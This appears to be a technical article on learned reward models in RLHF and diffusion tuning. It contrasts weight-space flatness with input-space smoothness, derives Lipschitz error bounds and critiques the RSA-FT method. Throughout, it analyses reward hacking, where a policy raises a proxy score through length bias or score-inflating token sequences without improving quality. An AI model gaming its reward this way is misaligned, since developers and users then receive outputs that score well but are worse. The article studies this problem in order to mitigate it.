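# Weight-space flatness and input-space smoothness of learned reward functions

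## What is perturbed and what is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score estimating how much people would like the response. Developers of language models and image generators use reward models because asking people to rate every output during training would be impractical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the generating model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, this training can lead to reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

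A reward model can be robust in two senses. It is flat if perturbing its weights changes its training loss little, and sharp if the loss changes a lot. It is smooth if perturbing a response changes its score little, and steep if the score changes a lot. A policy that hacks a reward model changes the responses, not the weights, so steepness is the relevant property, and a model with a flat training loss can still be steep.

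The literature uses "flat", "sharp" and "smooth" inconsistently. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) calls a reward "sharp" when it changes steeply with an image's pixels. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) uses "flat" and "sharp" for both the policy's parameters and its actions. Its term "β-smooth" refers to a limit on how fast the reward's gradient changes, not on how fast the reward itself changes.

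### The reward model and its loss

Most reward models for text start life as a language model. In the usual architecture, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) sets out, the developer joins prompt x and response y into one sequence, runs it through a pretrained transformer, takes the top-layer vector at the end-of-sequence token and maps that vector to a number with a linear layer:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

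Here h is the feature extractor, w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a constant. The symbol θ stands for all the weights, including those inside h. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, the outputs at earlier tokens are unused, so the score depends on the response only through one vector.

Because the head is linear, adding a vector v to the features changes the score by w·v for any response. *HARVE* (2026) uses this. It computes a "hacking direction" by averaging the shift in h from a good response to a hacked one, over cases in which a reward model scores the hacked response higher. A response that moves h along such a direction gets a higher score even if the direction is unrelated to quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) traces the problem to the reused extractor, whose features already encode signals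 that are irrelevant to preference.

The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. The margin is m = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, puts the probability that people prefer y₊ at σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss for the pair is

−log σ(m)

A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. The loss depends only on differences in score, so the constant b cancels, as does any amount that the model adds to every response to the same prompt. The training loss L(θ) is the average of this loss over all pairs.

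### What moves in each stage

During reward training the preference pairs stay fixed and θ moves. During policy optimization θ stays fixed and the responses move, because the policy's own weights φ change. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy's objective as a function of both sets of weights:

J(φ, θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy ‖ reference)

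The expectation is over prompts and over responses that the policy samples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses is from that of a reference model, usually the policy before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

For language models, the update works by sampling. In the variant that Ono and colleagues use, the policy writes K responses to a prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the K. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. It uses the values of the score but not its derivative with respect to the response. In the methods for image generators that Kim and Sim study, the whole path from the generator's weights to the score is differentiable, so training uses the gradient of the reward with respect to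 the pixels.

### Measures of flatness

Let H be the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, a small perturbation ε of the weights raises the loss by about ½ εᵀHε. Three measures of sharpness are in common use:

- the Hessian trace, tr(H), the sum of the second derivatives along each weight;
- the largest eigenvalue, λ₁(H), the curvature in the worst direction;
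- the worst rise in a ball, max L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every weight raises the loss by about ½ s² tr(H) on average, so the trace measures sensitivity to random noise. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this sensitivity at finite scale by averaging the rise over many random perturbations, scaled to the size of each weight, and dividing by s². As s shrinks, the result tends to half the trace of a correspondingly rescaled Hessian. The largest eigenvalue measures sensitivity to the worst perturbation, which at a minimum of the loss raises it by about ½ ρ² λ₁(H) within a small ball of radius ρ. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) favours the eigenvalue for comparing models, because the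 trace grows with the number of parameters.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced, trains on the worst loss in the ball instead of the loss at its centre:

minimize over θ: max L(θ + ε) subject to ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so SAM takes one step uphill, ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update requires two backward passes instead of one.

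Flatness has no agreed definition, as Josz (2025) states in *On the geometry of flat minima*. The function f = x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ from that paper shows how these measures can give different results. Every point with x₂ = 0 is a minimum, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at all of them. But a step of 0.5 in x₂ raises f by 0.25 from (0, 0) and by 6.5 from (10, 0), so the worst rise in a ball of that radius differs between the two points.

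Curvature also depends on how the function is parameterized. Doubling the scale of the features h and halving w leaves every score unchanged but quadruples the curvature of the loss along w. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, finds a similar defect in a popular flatness proxy for classifiers. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the proxy arbitrarily large. Even the ordinary convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles the proxy on average.

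### Measures of smoothness

Smoothness is a property of the function r alone, once one has chosen a way to represent the response and a distance between responses. Write z for the response in that representation, with the prompt fixed. The local measure is the norm of the input gradient, ‖∇r(z)‖. Over a region Z the measure is the Lipschitz constant,

K(Z) = sup |r(z) − r(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖ over all distinct z, z′ in Z

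The Lipschitz constant K(Z) is local if Z is a ball around one response, the case that *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) treats, and global if Z contains every possible input. If Z is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, K(Z) equals the largest gradient norm in Z (see the survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026).

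A reward model with a linear head has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖ with respect to its features. Its constant with respect to anything further upstream is at most ‖w‖ times the Lipschitz constant of the feature map h, and this second factor is hard to bound. Luo and colleagues point out that the dot-product self-attention in transformers has no global Lipschitz constant, since its sensitivity grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. Any useful statement about the smoothness of the usual text reward models is therefore local.

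### Where flatness and smoothness part

The table compares measures of flatness and smoothness with what policy optimization does to a reward model. It also includes adversarial training, a defence from image classification that trains a model on the worst small change to each input.

| | Perturbed | Measured | Where | Who chooses the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | Reward model's weights θ | Average training loss | Preference pairs | Chance |
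| Largest eigenvalue, SAM | Reward model's weights θ | Average training loss | Preference pairs | Adversary |
| Adversarial training | Inputs | Training loss | Around the training inputs | Adversary |
| Lipschitz constant | Response | Score | Every point of a region | Adversary |
| Policy optimization | Response, by way of φ | Score | The policy's own outputs | Optimizer that seeks a higher score |

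Adversarial training and SAM solve min-max problems of the same form, except that adversarial training perturbs the inputs and SAM perturbs the weights. Kim and Sim build their method on this parallel. However, a bound on one inner maximum does not by itself bound the other.

The step from loss to score matters because the Bradley-Terry loss compresses large margins. If a pair has a margin of 6 and the rejected response's score rises by one point, the loss rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0067. This barely changes the average loss over the dataset, but a policy that produces that response receives the full extra point of reward.

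Averaging can also hide the slopes of the losses on individual labels. Suppose three annotators compare the same two responses and two of them prefer the first. The average loss is lowest at m = log 2, where σ(m) = 2/3. At that margin the slopes for the three labels (−1/3, −1/3 and +2/3) cancel, but each single label's loss still changes at first order when the input moves. Opazo uses the same arithmetic against a published robustness certificate for classifiers that relies on curvature alone. In a three-example dataset, moving an input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on one example by more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows. Opazo also tested five image classifiers, each with 2,048 test images. Shifting the last-layer features in the worst direction by up to 0.3% of their length raised the loss by more than the curvature term in every instance.

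Ackermann and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry loss as a function of both the reward parameters θ and the policy parameters φ, because φ determines which responses people would compare. Reward training minimizes this loss at the initial policy's φ, but φ changes as the policy trains. The loss that matters is then the one at the current φ, and computing it requires collecting new comparisons.

Finally, the change in score depends heavily on how the perturbation is chosen. A random step of length ρ in d dimensions typically changes the score by about ρ‖∇r‖/√d, whereas a step along the gradient changes it by ρ‖∇r‖. With 4,096 dimensions the ratio is 64, so a reward can change little under random noise and still rise a lot under a directed search. A policy optimizer differs somewhat from a worst-case adversary. It seeks only changes that raise the score, can make only those that some setting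 of φ produces, and is not confined to a small ball. The KL term penalizes distance from the reference model but sets no hard limit on how far a single response may move.

### The policy's parameters, and the forms a response can take

The policy parameters φ are a third space that can be perturbed, besides the reward model's weights and the responses. J(φ, θ) is also called "flat" if it changes little when φ moves, but this flatness concerns the policy. Ackermann and colleagues penalize the squared gradient norm ‖∇J‖² with respect to φ. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to a language model's own parameters while training it on rewards that a program can verify, a setting in which there may be no learned reward model. Kim and Sim perturb the image in one version of their method and the generator's weights (θ in their notation, φ here) in another, then combine the two. None of these methods perturbs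 the reward model's weights.

A response can be represented in several ways, and a smoothness claim means little unless it specifies which one. Tokens are discrete, so the smallest possible change is to swap one token, and the reward has no gradient with respect to them. The reward does have a gradient with respect to embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens, though most nearby points correspond to no text. A response can also be represented as the features h, the pixels of an image, or a continuous action such as the force that a robot's motor applies. A reward with a small ‖w‖ may be smooth in h but steep in the embeddings, because a small change in the embeddings can change h sharply. Ackermann and colleagues prove their results for continuous actions and acknowledge that a suitable distance is difficult to define for language models.

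### Why flatness was expected to matter

Interest in flat minima goes back to an argument about description length. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) observed that the weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe than those at a sharp one, because many of them can be stated with low precision without changing the network's behaviour much. They defined a box around the weight vector inside which the network's outputs stay almost the same, and counted the bits as minus the sum of the logarithms of the box's half-widths, so doubling the tolerance on one weight saves one bit. They also required each weight's tolerance to contribute equally to the change in output. By the minimum description length principle, a network with a shorter description is simpler and should overfit less.

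Their first experiment measured generalization to new data from the same source as the training data. They trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points and tested them on 120,000 more. Ordinary training ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above the lowest possible error, and their flat-minimum search ended within 0.25 points of it.

Later work has weakened the link between flatness and generalization but not refuted it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argued that the original derivation relies on strong approximations and that the notion of flatness needs rethinking for deep networks. In experiments by Foret and colleagues, SAM cut the test error of one image classifier from 2.2% to 1.6%. But sharpness has been an unreliable predictor of generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that the usual measures correlate with generalization less well than expected and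 sometimes in the wrong direction. Cheng and colleagues get better results by combining sharpness with a measure of complexity and using larger perturbations, and they find that measures based on infinitesimal perturbations can fail.

Even at its strongest, the argument covers only new examples from the training distribution. The bound that motivates SAM limits the expected loss on that distribution, which for a reward model consists of pairs of responses from the initial policy. Policy optimization moves the policy away from those responses, and Ono and colleagues note that reward hacking gets worse as the policy moves further. Responses that the initial policy was very unlikely to generate have almost no weight in the bound, however high the reward model scores them.

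## What a smooth reward limits when a policy optimizes it

A smooth learned reward limits how fast its error can grow as the policy moves away from the preference data. How much protection this gives depends on the initial error, how fast true quality can change, and how one measures the distance between two responses.

### The error bound

Let r be the learned reward and r* the true one, meaning the score that would reflect exactly what people want. Let z₀ be a training response at which the two differ by at most ε, and let z be another response to the same prompt at distance d from z₀. Write L and L* for the Lipschitz constants of r and r* over a region that contains both responses (L no longer stands for the training loss). Going from z₀ to z changes r by at most Ld and r* by at most L*d. By the triangle inequality,

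|r(z) − r*(z)| ≤ ε + (L + L*)d

Suppose ε = 0.1, L* = 1 and d = 2. With L = 5, the error at z is at most 0.1 + 6 × 2 = 12.1, and with L = 1 it is at most 0.1 + 2 × 2 = 4.1. Lowering L further cannot bring this bound below 2.1, because the true reward can still change by 2 while the learned reward stays constant.

The policy can gain at most Ld in score by moving from z₀ to z, a limit of 10 points when L = 5 and 2 points when L = 1. True quality can fall by at most L*d over the same move, and smoothing the learned reward does not change this bound. Smoothing therefore reduces the possible gain from a bad move, making it easier for a KL penalty to outweigh, but it does not rule the move out.

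Too much smoothing can make a learned reward inaccurate on the training responses. If two training responses are at distance 2 and their true scores differ by 2, as L* = 1 allows, a learned reward with L = 0.5 can separate them by at most 1. It must then be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them, so ε rises from 0.1 to at least 0.5. Dividing every score by five would cut L from 5 to 1 without changing which responses score highest, but the scores at the training responses would no longer match the true ones.

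The bound is a worst case. The error grows at a rate set by the Lipschitz constant of the difference r − r*, which is zero if the learned reward is right everywhere. This constant reaches L + L* only if r increases at its fastest in a direction where r* decreases at its fastest. Computing it requires knowing r*. Even ε requires a convention, because the Bradley-Terry loss fixes only differences in score, so one must first shift r for each prompt to line it up with r*.

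Similar reasoning is older than RLHF. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds a learned environment model's error over many steps using the model's one-step accuracy and Lipschitz constant. The assumption that the true reward is Lipschitz is also common. Ackermann and colleagues need it for part of their proof about gradient regularization of the policy.

### How large the constant is

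For transformers, the values of L that anyone can guarantee either come with a large loss of accuracy or are too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training and combined the layers' constants into a bound for the whole network. A language model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly in internet text, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With L that large, the formula above still holds but gives no useful information about the error.

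The network's output probably varies much less than such a bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the baseline. Both were language models, not reward models, but most text reward models use the same architecture.

Sampling gives much lower figures. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) divides the change in reward by the distance travelled in a diffusion model's latent space, over many ordinary image generations. The largest ratio for each reward function was between 0.0018 and 0.0025, and the paper concludes that Lipschitz continuity is a universal property of these rewards. But the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on L, and the images came from a model not yet tuned against a reward, so no optimizer had searched for steep directions. The ratios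 are also small partly because they are measured per unit of latent distance, and distances between latents can be large.

### A small bias over a long distance

A small Lipschitz constant L does not help much if the policy can change its responses a lot. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for each extra token, whatever the token contributes. This reward is very smooth per token, but a policy that makes its responses 500 tokens longer gains 5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 5-point margin means a 99.3% predicted probability that the longer response is preferred.

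Such a bias is hard to notice in the training data. If the two responses in a typical pair differ by 20 tokens, the bias shifts the margin by 0.2, which moves an even prediction only from 50% to 55%. No single step of the policy looks suspicious either, because the score never jumps.

Length bias is the best-documented real case. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots one reward model's scores for 4,000 responses against their length and finds a strong correlation, which could simply mean that longer answers were better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal et al., 2023) follows the effect through policy training in three settings and finds that longer responses accounted for most of the gain in reward. A reward that measured only length reproduced most of the downstream improvement from RLHF. The paper traces the bias mainly to the reward models.

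The constant slope of 0.01 is a simplification. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticizes earlier corrections for assuming a linear relation between length and reward, or for leaving the relation unspecified, and fits it with a small separate model.

A reward that rises steadily can be correct. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) tests a reward model for writing quality on passages revised by expert editors, with about eight edits per passage. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited versions. The score rises as steadily as in the length example, but here quality presumably rises too, so smoothness cannot distinguish the two cases.

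Local smoothness around a high-scoring response also does not show that the response is good. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched for token sequences that inflate the scores of flawed mathematical solutions. They found that the inflated scores tend to lie on wide peaks, where small changes to the sequence leave the score high.

### Which distance

Changing the unit of distance doesn't change the bound. If a token has four characters on average, counting characters instead of tokens divides L by four and multiplies d by four. Switching to a different distance measure is a harder problem because it can change which of two responses is closer to a third. Either the learned reward or the true reward can then be smooth under one measure and steep under another.

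**Edit distance.** The usual definition of a Lipschitz constant assumes vectors of real numbers. For text, Luo and colleagues point to the Levenshtein distance as a proper replacement, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives a Lipschitz bound for convolutional text classifiers with respect to Levenshtein distance. The bound, G, is the product of the largest change that one edit can make to the sequence of character vectors, the maximum amplification by each layer, and the distance between the output weights of the two classes. If the classifier favours the correct class by a margin g, an attacker needs at least g/G edits to overturn the decision.

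On a sentiment dataset, ordinary training gave accuracies of 86% to 89% and values of G from 129 to 2,850 per edit, depending on the norm. These bounds could not certify any test sentence against even one edit. Forcing G down to 1 made some certificates possible but cut accuracy to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The method does not cover transformers, because they have no global Lipschitz constant and their tokenizers merge characters before the network processes them.

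Part of this drawback is unavoidable, since a correct scorer should sometimes change its score sharply after a small edit. Changing "x = 3" to "x = 8" takes one edit and can make a right answer wrong. If the true scores of the two answers differ by 2 points, L* is at least 2 per edit. A learned reward with L = 0.1 would have to be wrong by at least 0.95 on one of them. A paraphrase of the same solution may require dozens of edits but should get the same score.

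Tiwari and colleagues measured how two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution from 0 to 1, respond to rewording and to changes in meaning. Rephrasing the steps changed the score by an average of −0.01 for the first model and −0.02 for the second. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched it lowered the scores by 0.85 and 0.45. These drops are extremely steep relative to the edit distance, but a good scorer should produce them. The second model was too smooth in another test, where inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered its score by only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for the first. Paraphrase tests for ordinary reward models, such as *reWordBench* (2025), check only whether the score stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

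*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that reward models with access to a reference answer separated responses that differed by only a few edits. A generative reward model without a reference answer readily picked up coarse differences but gave responses that differed by a few edits nearly the same score, so it is the smoother model when smoothness is measured by edit distance.

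**Embedding distance.** Developers train text embedding models to map a whole text to one vector and to place texts with similar meanings close together. Distance between these vectors handles numbers badly, even though its link to meaning might make it seem better suited to rewards than edit distance.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on questions that each came with two answers differing in a single number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", for instance, one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other 5%. On average, the correct answer's vector was closer to the question's vector in only 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did best on numbers such as 0.8 and were at chance on four-digit integers.

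Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, compared distances between physical measurements with distances between their embeddings in 24 models. In the two models examined most closely, the embedding of "2.5 meters" was closer to that of "7.5 meters" than to that of "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike. Across all 24 models, the embeddings correctly showed which of two measurements was closer to a third 68% of the time, and the best model's did so 75% of the time. Reweighting the embedding dimensions helped only slightly, so the problem is not mainly how the distance combines them.

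In a reward model, a right and a wrong answer can therefore have almost the same vector. If their true scores differ by 2 and their vectors are 0.05 apart, L* is at least 40, and the bound is too loose to help much at any useful distance.

**Closeness in meaning.** The ideal distance would be small for a paraphrase and large for a changed answer. One could define it as the difference in true reward, |r*(z) − r*(z′)|, which makes L* exactly 1. But computing that distance requires the true reward, which would make a learned one unnecessary. In practice, people or strong language models judge whether two texts are equivalent, as Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o do for their paraphrases. This gives equivalence judgments for selected pairs, not a distance over all the responses a policy might reach.

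### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Images avoid some of these difficulties because pixel values are continuous, and a very small change in them should not change how good an image looks. Kim and Sim use this property to measure the steepness of an image reward and to reduce its effect on training, without retraining the reward model.

Their measure is the average drop in reward under the worst small change to a generated image:

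S₁ = E[r(x) − min r(x + δ)] over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ρ

A single step of length ρ against the input gradient approximates the minimum. For small ρ, the reward drops by about ρ‖∇r(x)‖, so S₁ is roughly ρ times the average norm of the input gradient at the generator's own outputs.

The training method, which they call RSA-FT, replaces the reward of an image with an estimate of the lowest reward nearby. They define "nearby" in two ways:

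- In image space, the generator produces an image, the method moves the pixels by ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and the generator trains on the gradient at the shifted image.
- In parameter space, the method shifts the generator's weights φ by ρ_w in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and generates the image with the shifted weights from the same starting noise. The resulting gradient updates the original weights, as in SAM.

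The full method generates an image with shifted weights, shifts that image's pixels, and treats both shifts as constants when it computes the gradient.

Replacing the reward at each point with the lowest reward within a ball of radius ρ removes peaks narrower than the ball but leaves long slopes intact. If r is linear, this minimum is exactly ρ‖∇r‖ below r everywhere, so the gradient is unchanged. A bias like the one toward length would therefore remain, as would a wide peak.

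The neighbourhood is also very small. Kim and Sim use ρ = 0.01 with a Euclidean distance. Taken literally, this spreads a step of length 0.01 over the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 colour image, or about 0.00001 per value. By comparison, one level of 8-bit brightness is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

#### Results

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing gradient-based methods for tuning image generators. The methods differ mainly in which denoising steps they differentiate through, and all four maximize HPSv2, a reward model for images. The evaluation also uses PickScore and ImageReward, two other reward models trained on human preferences. The table gives the ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

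| Method and score | No smoothing | Image only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT, HPSv2.1 | 26.87 | 27.30 | 27.83 | 28.28 |
| DRaFT, PickScore | 20.67 | 20.82 | 20.78 | 20.91 |
| DRaFT, ImageReward | 0.126 | 0.182 | 0.157 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp, HPSv2.1 | 25.12 | 30.98 | 31.56 | 32.02 |
| AlignProp, PickScore | 20.35 | 21.22 | 21.43 | 21.53 |
| AlignProp, ImageReward | 0.032 | 0.453 | 0.511 | 0.528 |
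| ReFL, HPSv2.1 | 34.95 | 35.67 | 35.77 | 35.81 |
| ReFL, PickScore | 21.96 | 22.01 | 22.01 | 22.13 |
| ReFL, ImageReward | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.882 | 0.932 |
| DRTune, HPSv2.1 | 34.93 | 35.09 | 34.81 | 35.57 |
| DRTune, PickScore | 21.91 | 21.83 | 21.83 | 21.92 |
| DRTune, ImageReward | 0.842 | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.903 |

Combining the two kinds of smoothing gives the highest value in every row. Kim and Sim also write that each kind helps on every score, but with DRTune, either one alone lowers PickScore, and smoothing over weights also lowers HPSv2.1. Some figures differ between the paper's tables. For example, the ImageReward for DRTune with RSA-FT is 1.452 in the main results but 0.903 in the ablation and the paper's text.

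On larger generators, RSA-FT still improves most scores, but by less. With SDXL and DRTune, it raised HPSv2.1 from 32.36 to 33.74, PickScore from 22.78 to 22.94 and ImageReward from 1.095 to 1.208. On Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary DRTune led to mild reward hacking, raising HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.31 while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.33. With RSA-FT, HPSv2.1 reached 31.86 and PickScore was 22.41, about the same as before tuning. On Flux.1-dev, the most recent generator in the study, RSA-FT raised HPSv2.1 by 0.16 to 0.26 points. The method also helped when training combined two or three reward models.

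The size of the perturbation matters somewhat. On Stable Diffusion 3, an image step of 0.1 gave a PickScore of 22.245, worse than no smoothing, while steps of 0.01 and 0.001 gave 22.402 and 22.391. In a sweep over weight perturbations, the best run reached 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore. Both scores are higher than the full method's on the same generator, so the advantage of combining image and weight perturbations may not carry over from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

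### Whether steepness explains the hacking

Kim and Sim begin their argument for RSA-FT by tracking S₁ and the two outside scores while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT. Over the course of training, S₁ correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669. They take this as confirmation that a reward generalizes worse where it is steep.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because both quantities drift during training, and any two quantities that drift will correlate whether or not one affects the other. If S₁ correlated with the training step at 0.9 and PickScore correlated with it at −0.89, the shared drift alone would produce a correlation of −0.80. Correlating the changes between successive checkpoints would remove most of this effect, as would checking whether images at steeper points look worse than others from the same checkpoint. Kim and Sim report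 neither analysis. They also chose the one-step version of S₁ over multi-step versions because it correlated best, which tends to inflate the reported correlation.

The reward model stayed fixed during the run, and S₁ changed only because the generator moved to other images. The correlation therefore reflects differences between regions of one reward function, and cannot show that a smoother reward model would resist hacking better.

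PickScore and ImageReward are also learned rewards and may share weaknesses with HPSv2. An image that exploits a shared weakness would raise all three scores. Kim and Sim acknowledge that the comparison works only if the models fail in different ways. They also ran a check with 17 human raters, which they describe as supporting evidence without the statistical power to be conclusive.

The training results are better evidence than the correlation, because in training Kim and Sim changed the smoothing and kept the rest of the setup the same. But the results do not show why RSA-FT helped. If it worked only by preventing the generator from raising HPSv2.1 without improving the images, that score should have stayed level or fallen while the others improved. Instead, it rose in all four methods, by almost 7 points for AlignProp. RSA-FT may simply make the optimization work better, and the other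 scores would rise along with HPSv2.1 because they generally favor similar images. Comparing generators at equal HPSv2.1 would help separate these explanations.

A shorter distance travelled could also explain the gains. Kim and Sim measured how far the tuned generators' images had moved from the original model's, using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. With RSA-FT, this distance fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL, which may therefore have benefited from a smaller d in the error bound as well as a less steep reward. For DRTune the distance rose slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9, so a shorter distance cannot explain its gains. A control with random perturbations of the same size would show whether the worst-case direction matters, but Kim and Sim leave averaging over random noise to future work.

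## How network layers tie weight sensitivity to input sensitivity

A flat training loss would help against reward hacking if it also made the reward smoother. The structure of neural networks gives a partial reason to expect this, though the definitions of flatness and smoothness do not. A network usually starts by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, and changing the input can have the same effect on the product as changing the weights.

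Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté (2019), in *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting*, used the loss's curvature in both the weights and the inputs to judge how well a forecasting network would generalize. Ma and Ying (2021) later gave a simple inequality between weight sensitivity and input sensitivity in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. The inequality holds for any network whose first step is a matrix multiplication, but it is much weaker for a reward model trained on preference pairs.

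### Turning an input change into a weight change

Let x be the whole vector that enters the network, with prompt and response together, and let w be the weights of one neuron in the first layer. The neuron computes w·x. If the input moves by δ, a change v in the weights can produce the same result with the original input:

w·(x + δ) = (w + v)·x, where v = (w·δ / ‖x‖²) x

If w = (1, 2) and x = (3, 4), then w·x = 11. Moving the input by δ = (0.1, 0.2) raises the product to 11.5. The formula gives the weight change v = (0.06, 0.08), and (w + v)·x = (1.06, 2.08)·(3, 4) is also 11.5.

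This v is the smallest weight change that imitates δ, and its length is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. In the example, δ has length 0.22 and v has length 0.1. The larger the input, the smaller the weight change needed to imitate a given δ.

The same holds for a whole layer with weight matrix W. Setting V = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² gives W(x + δ) = (W + V)x, so the later layers receive the same vector whether the input changes by δ or the weights change by V. The size of V is at most ‖W‖‖δ‖/‖x‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If no weight change up to that size alters the output at x by much, then no input change of size ‖δ‖ does either.

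The converse does not hold, because a network can be sensitive to its weights without being sensitive to its input. Suppose a layer has one input and two neurons, and the second neuron's weight is zero. Changing that weight can alter the output, but no change in the input passes through that neuron.

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs normalized networks whose sensitivity to the input grows exponentially with depth. It then uses the identity to obtain the same exponential growth in sensitivity to the weights, holding the input fixed and changing only the first-layer weights.

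### Ma and Ying's inequality

For very small changes, the identity becomes a relation between gradients. The network's output f can be written as a function of u = W₁x, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and x is the input. Backpropagation computes g, the gradient of f with respect to u, and uses it to compute the gradients with respect to both W₁ and x.

1. Each entry of W₁ multiplies one entry of x, so the gradient for W₁ is the matrix g xᵀ. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖g‖‖x‖.
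2. The input reaches u through W₁, so the gradient for x is W₁ᵀg. Its norm is at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖.
3. Step 1 gives ‖g‖ = ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖/‖x‖. Substituting this into step 2 gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

The subscripts name the variable that moves. Equality holds if g points in the direction that W₁ᵀ stretches most.

We can check the bound by hand for a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w·x). With a = 1, w = (1, 2) and x = (3, 4), the input gradient is aw = (1, 2), with norm √5, and the gradient for w is ax = (3, 4), with norm 5. The right-hand side is (√5/5) × 5 = √5, so the bound holds with equality. This is always true for a single neuron, because g is then a single number and has no direction that could make the bound loose.

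The derivation treats every entry of W₁ as a separate weight. Ma and Ying state that the form f(W₁x) also covers convolutional networks and transformers, but those networks reuse the same weights at several positions. The gradient for a reused weight is a sum over those positions, and its terms can cancel. For example, f(x) = k(x₁ − x₂) uses the weight k twice. At x = (1, 1), its gradient with respect to k is zero, but its input gradient with k = 1 has norm √2. The inequality fails there if k is counted as a single weight.

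### From gradients to the Hessian trace

Flatness concerns the training loss, so the next step is to get from the gradient of the output to the Hessian of the loss. Ma and Ying assume square loss, the average of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n training examples. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights gives two terms for each example:

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f

If the network fits every example exactly, the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero and the second term disappears. The Hessian trace tr(H) is then the average of ‖∇f‖² over the examples, with the gradient taken over all the weights. Since W₁ is only part of the weights, its gradient cannot be larger than the full one, and the inequality becomes

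average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr(H)

A flatter minimum lowers an upper bound on the average squared steepness of the learned reward function at the training inputs, provided the first-layer weights do not grow and no input is close to zero.

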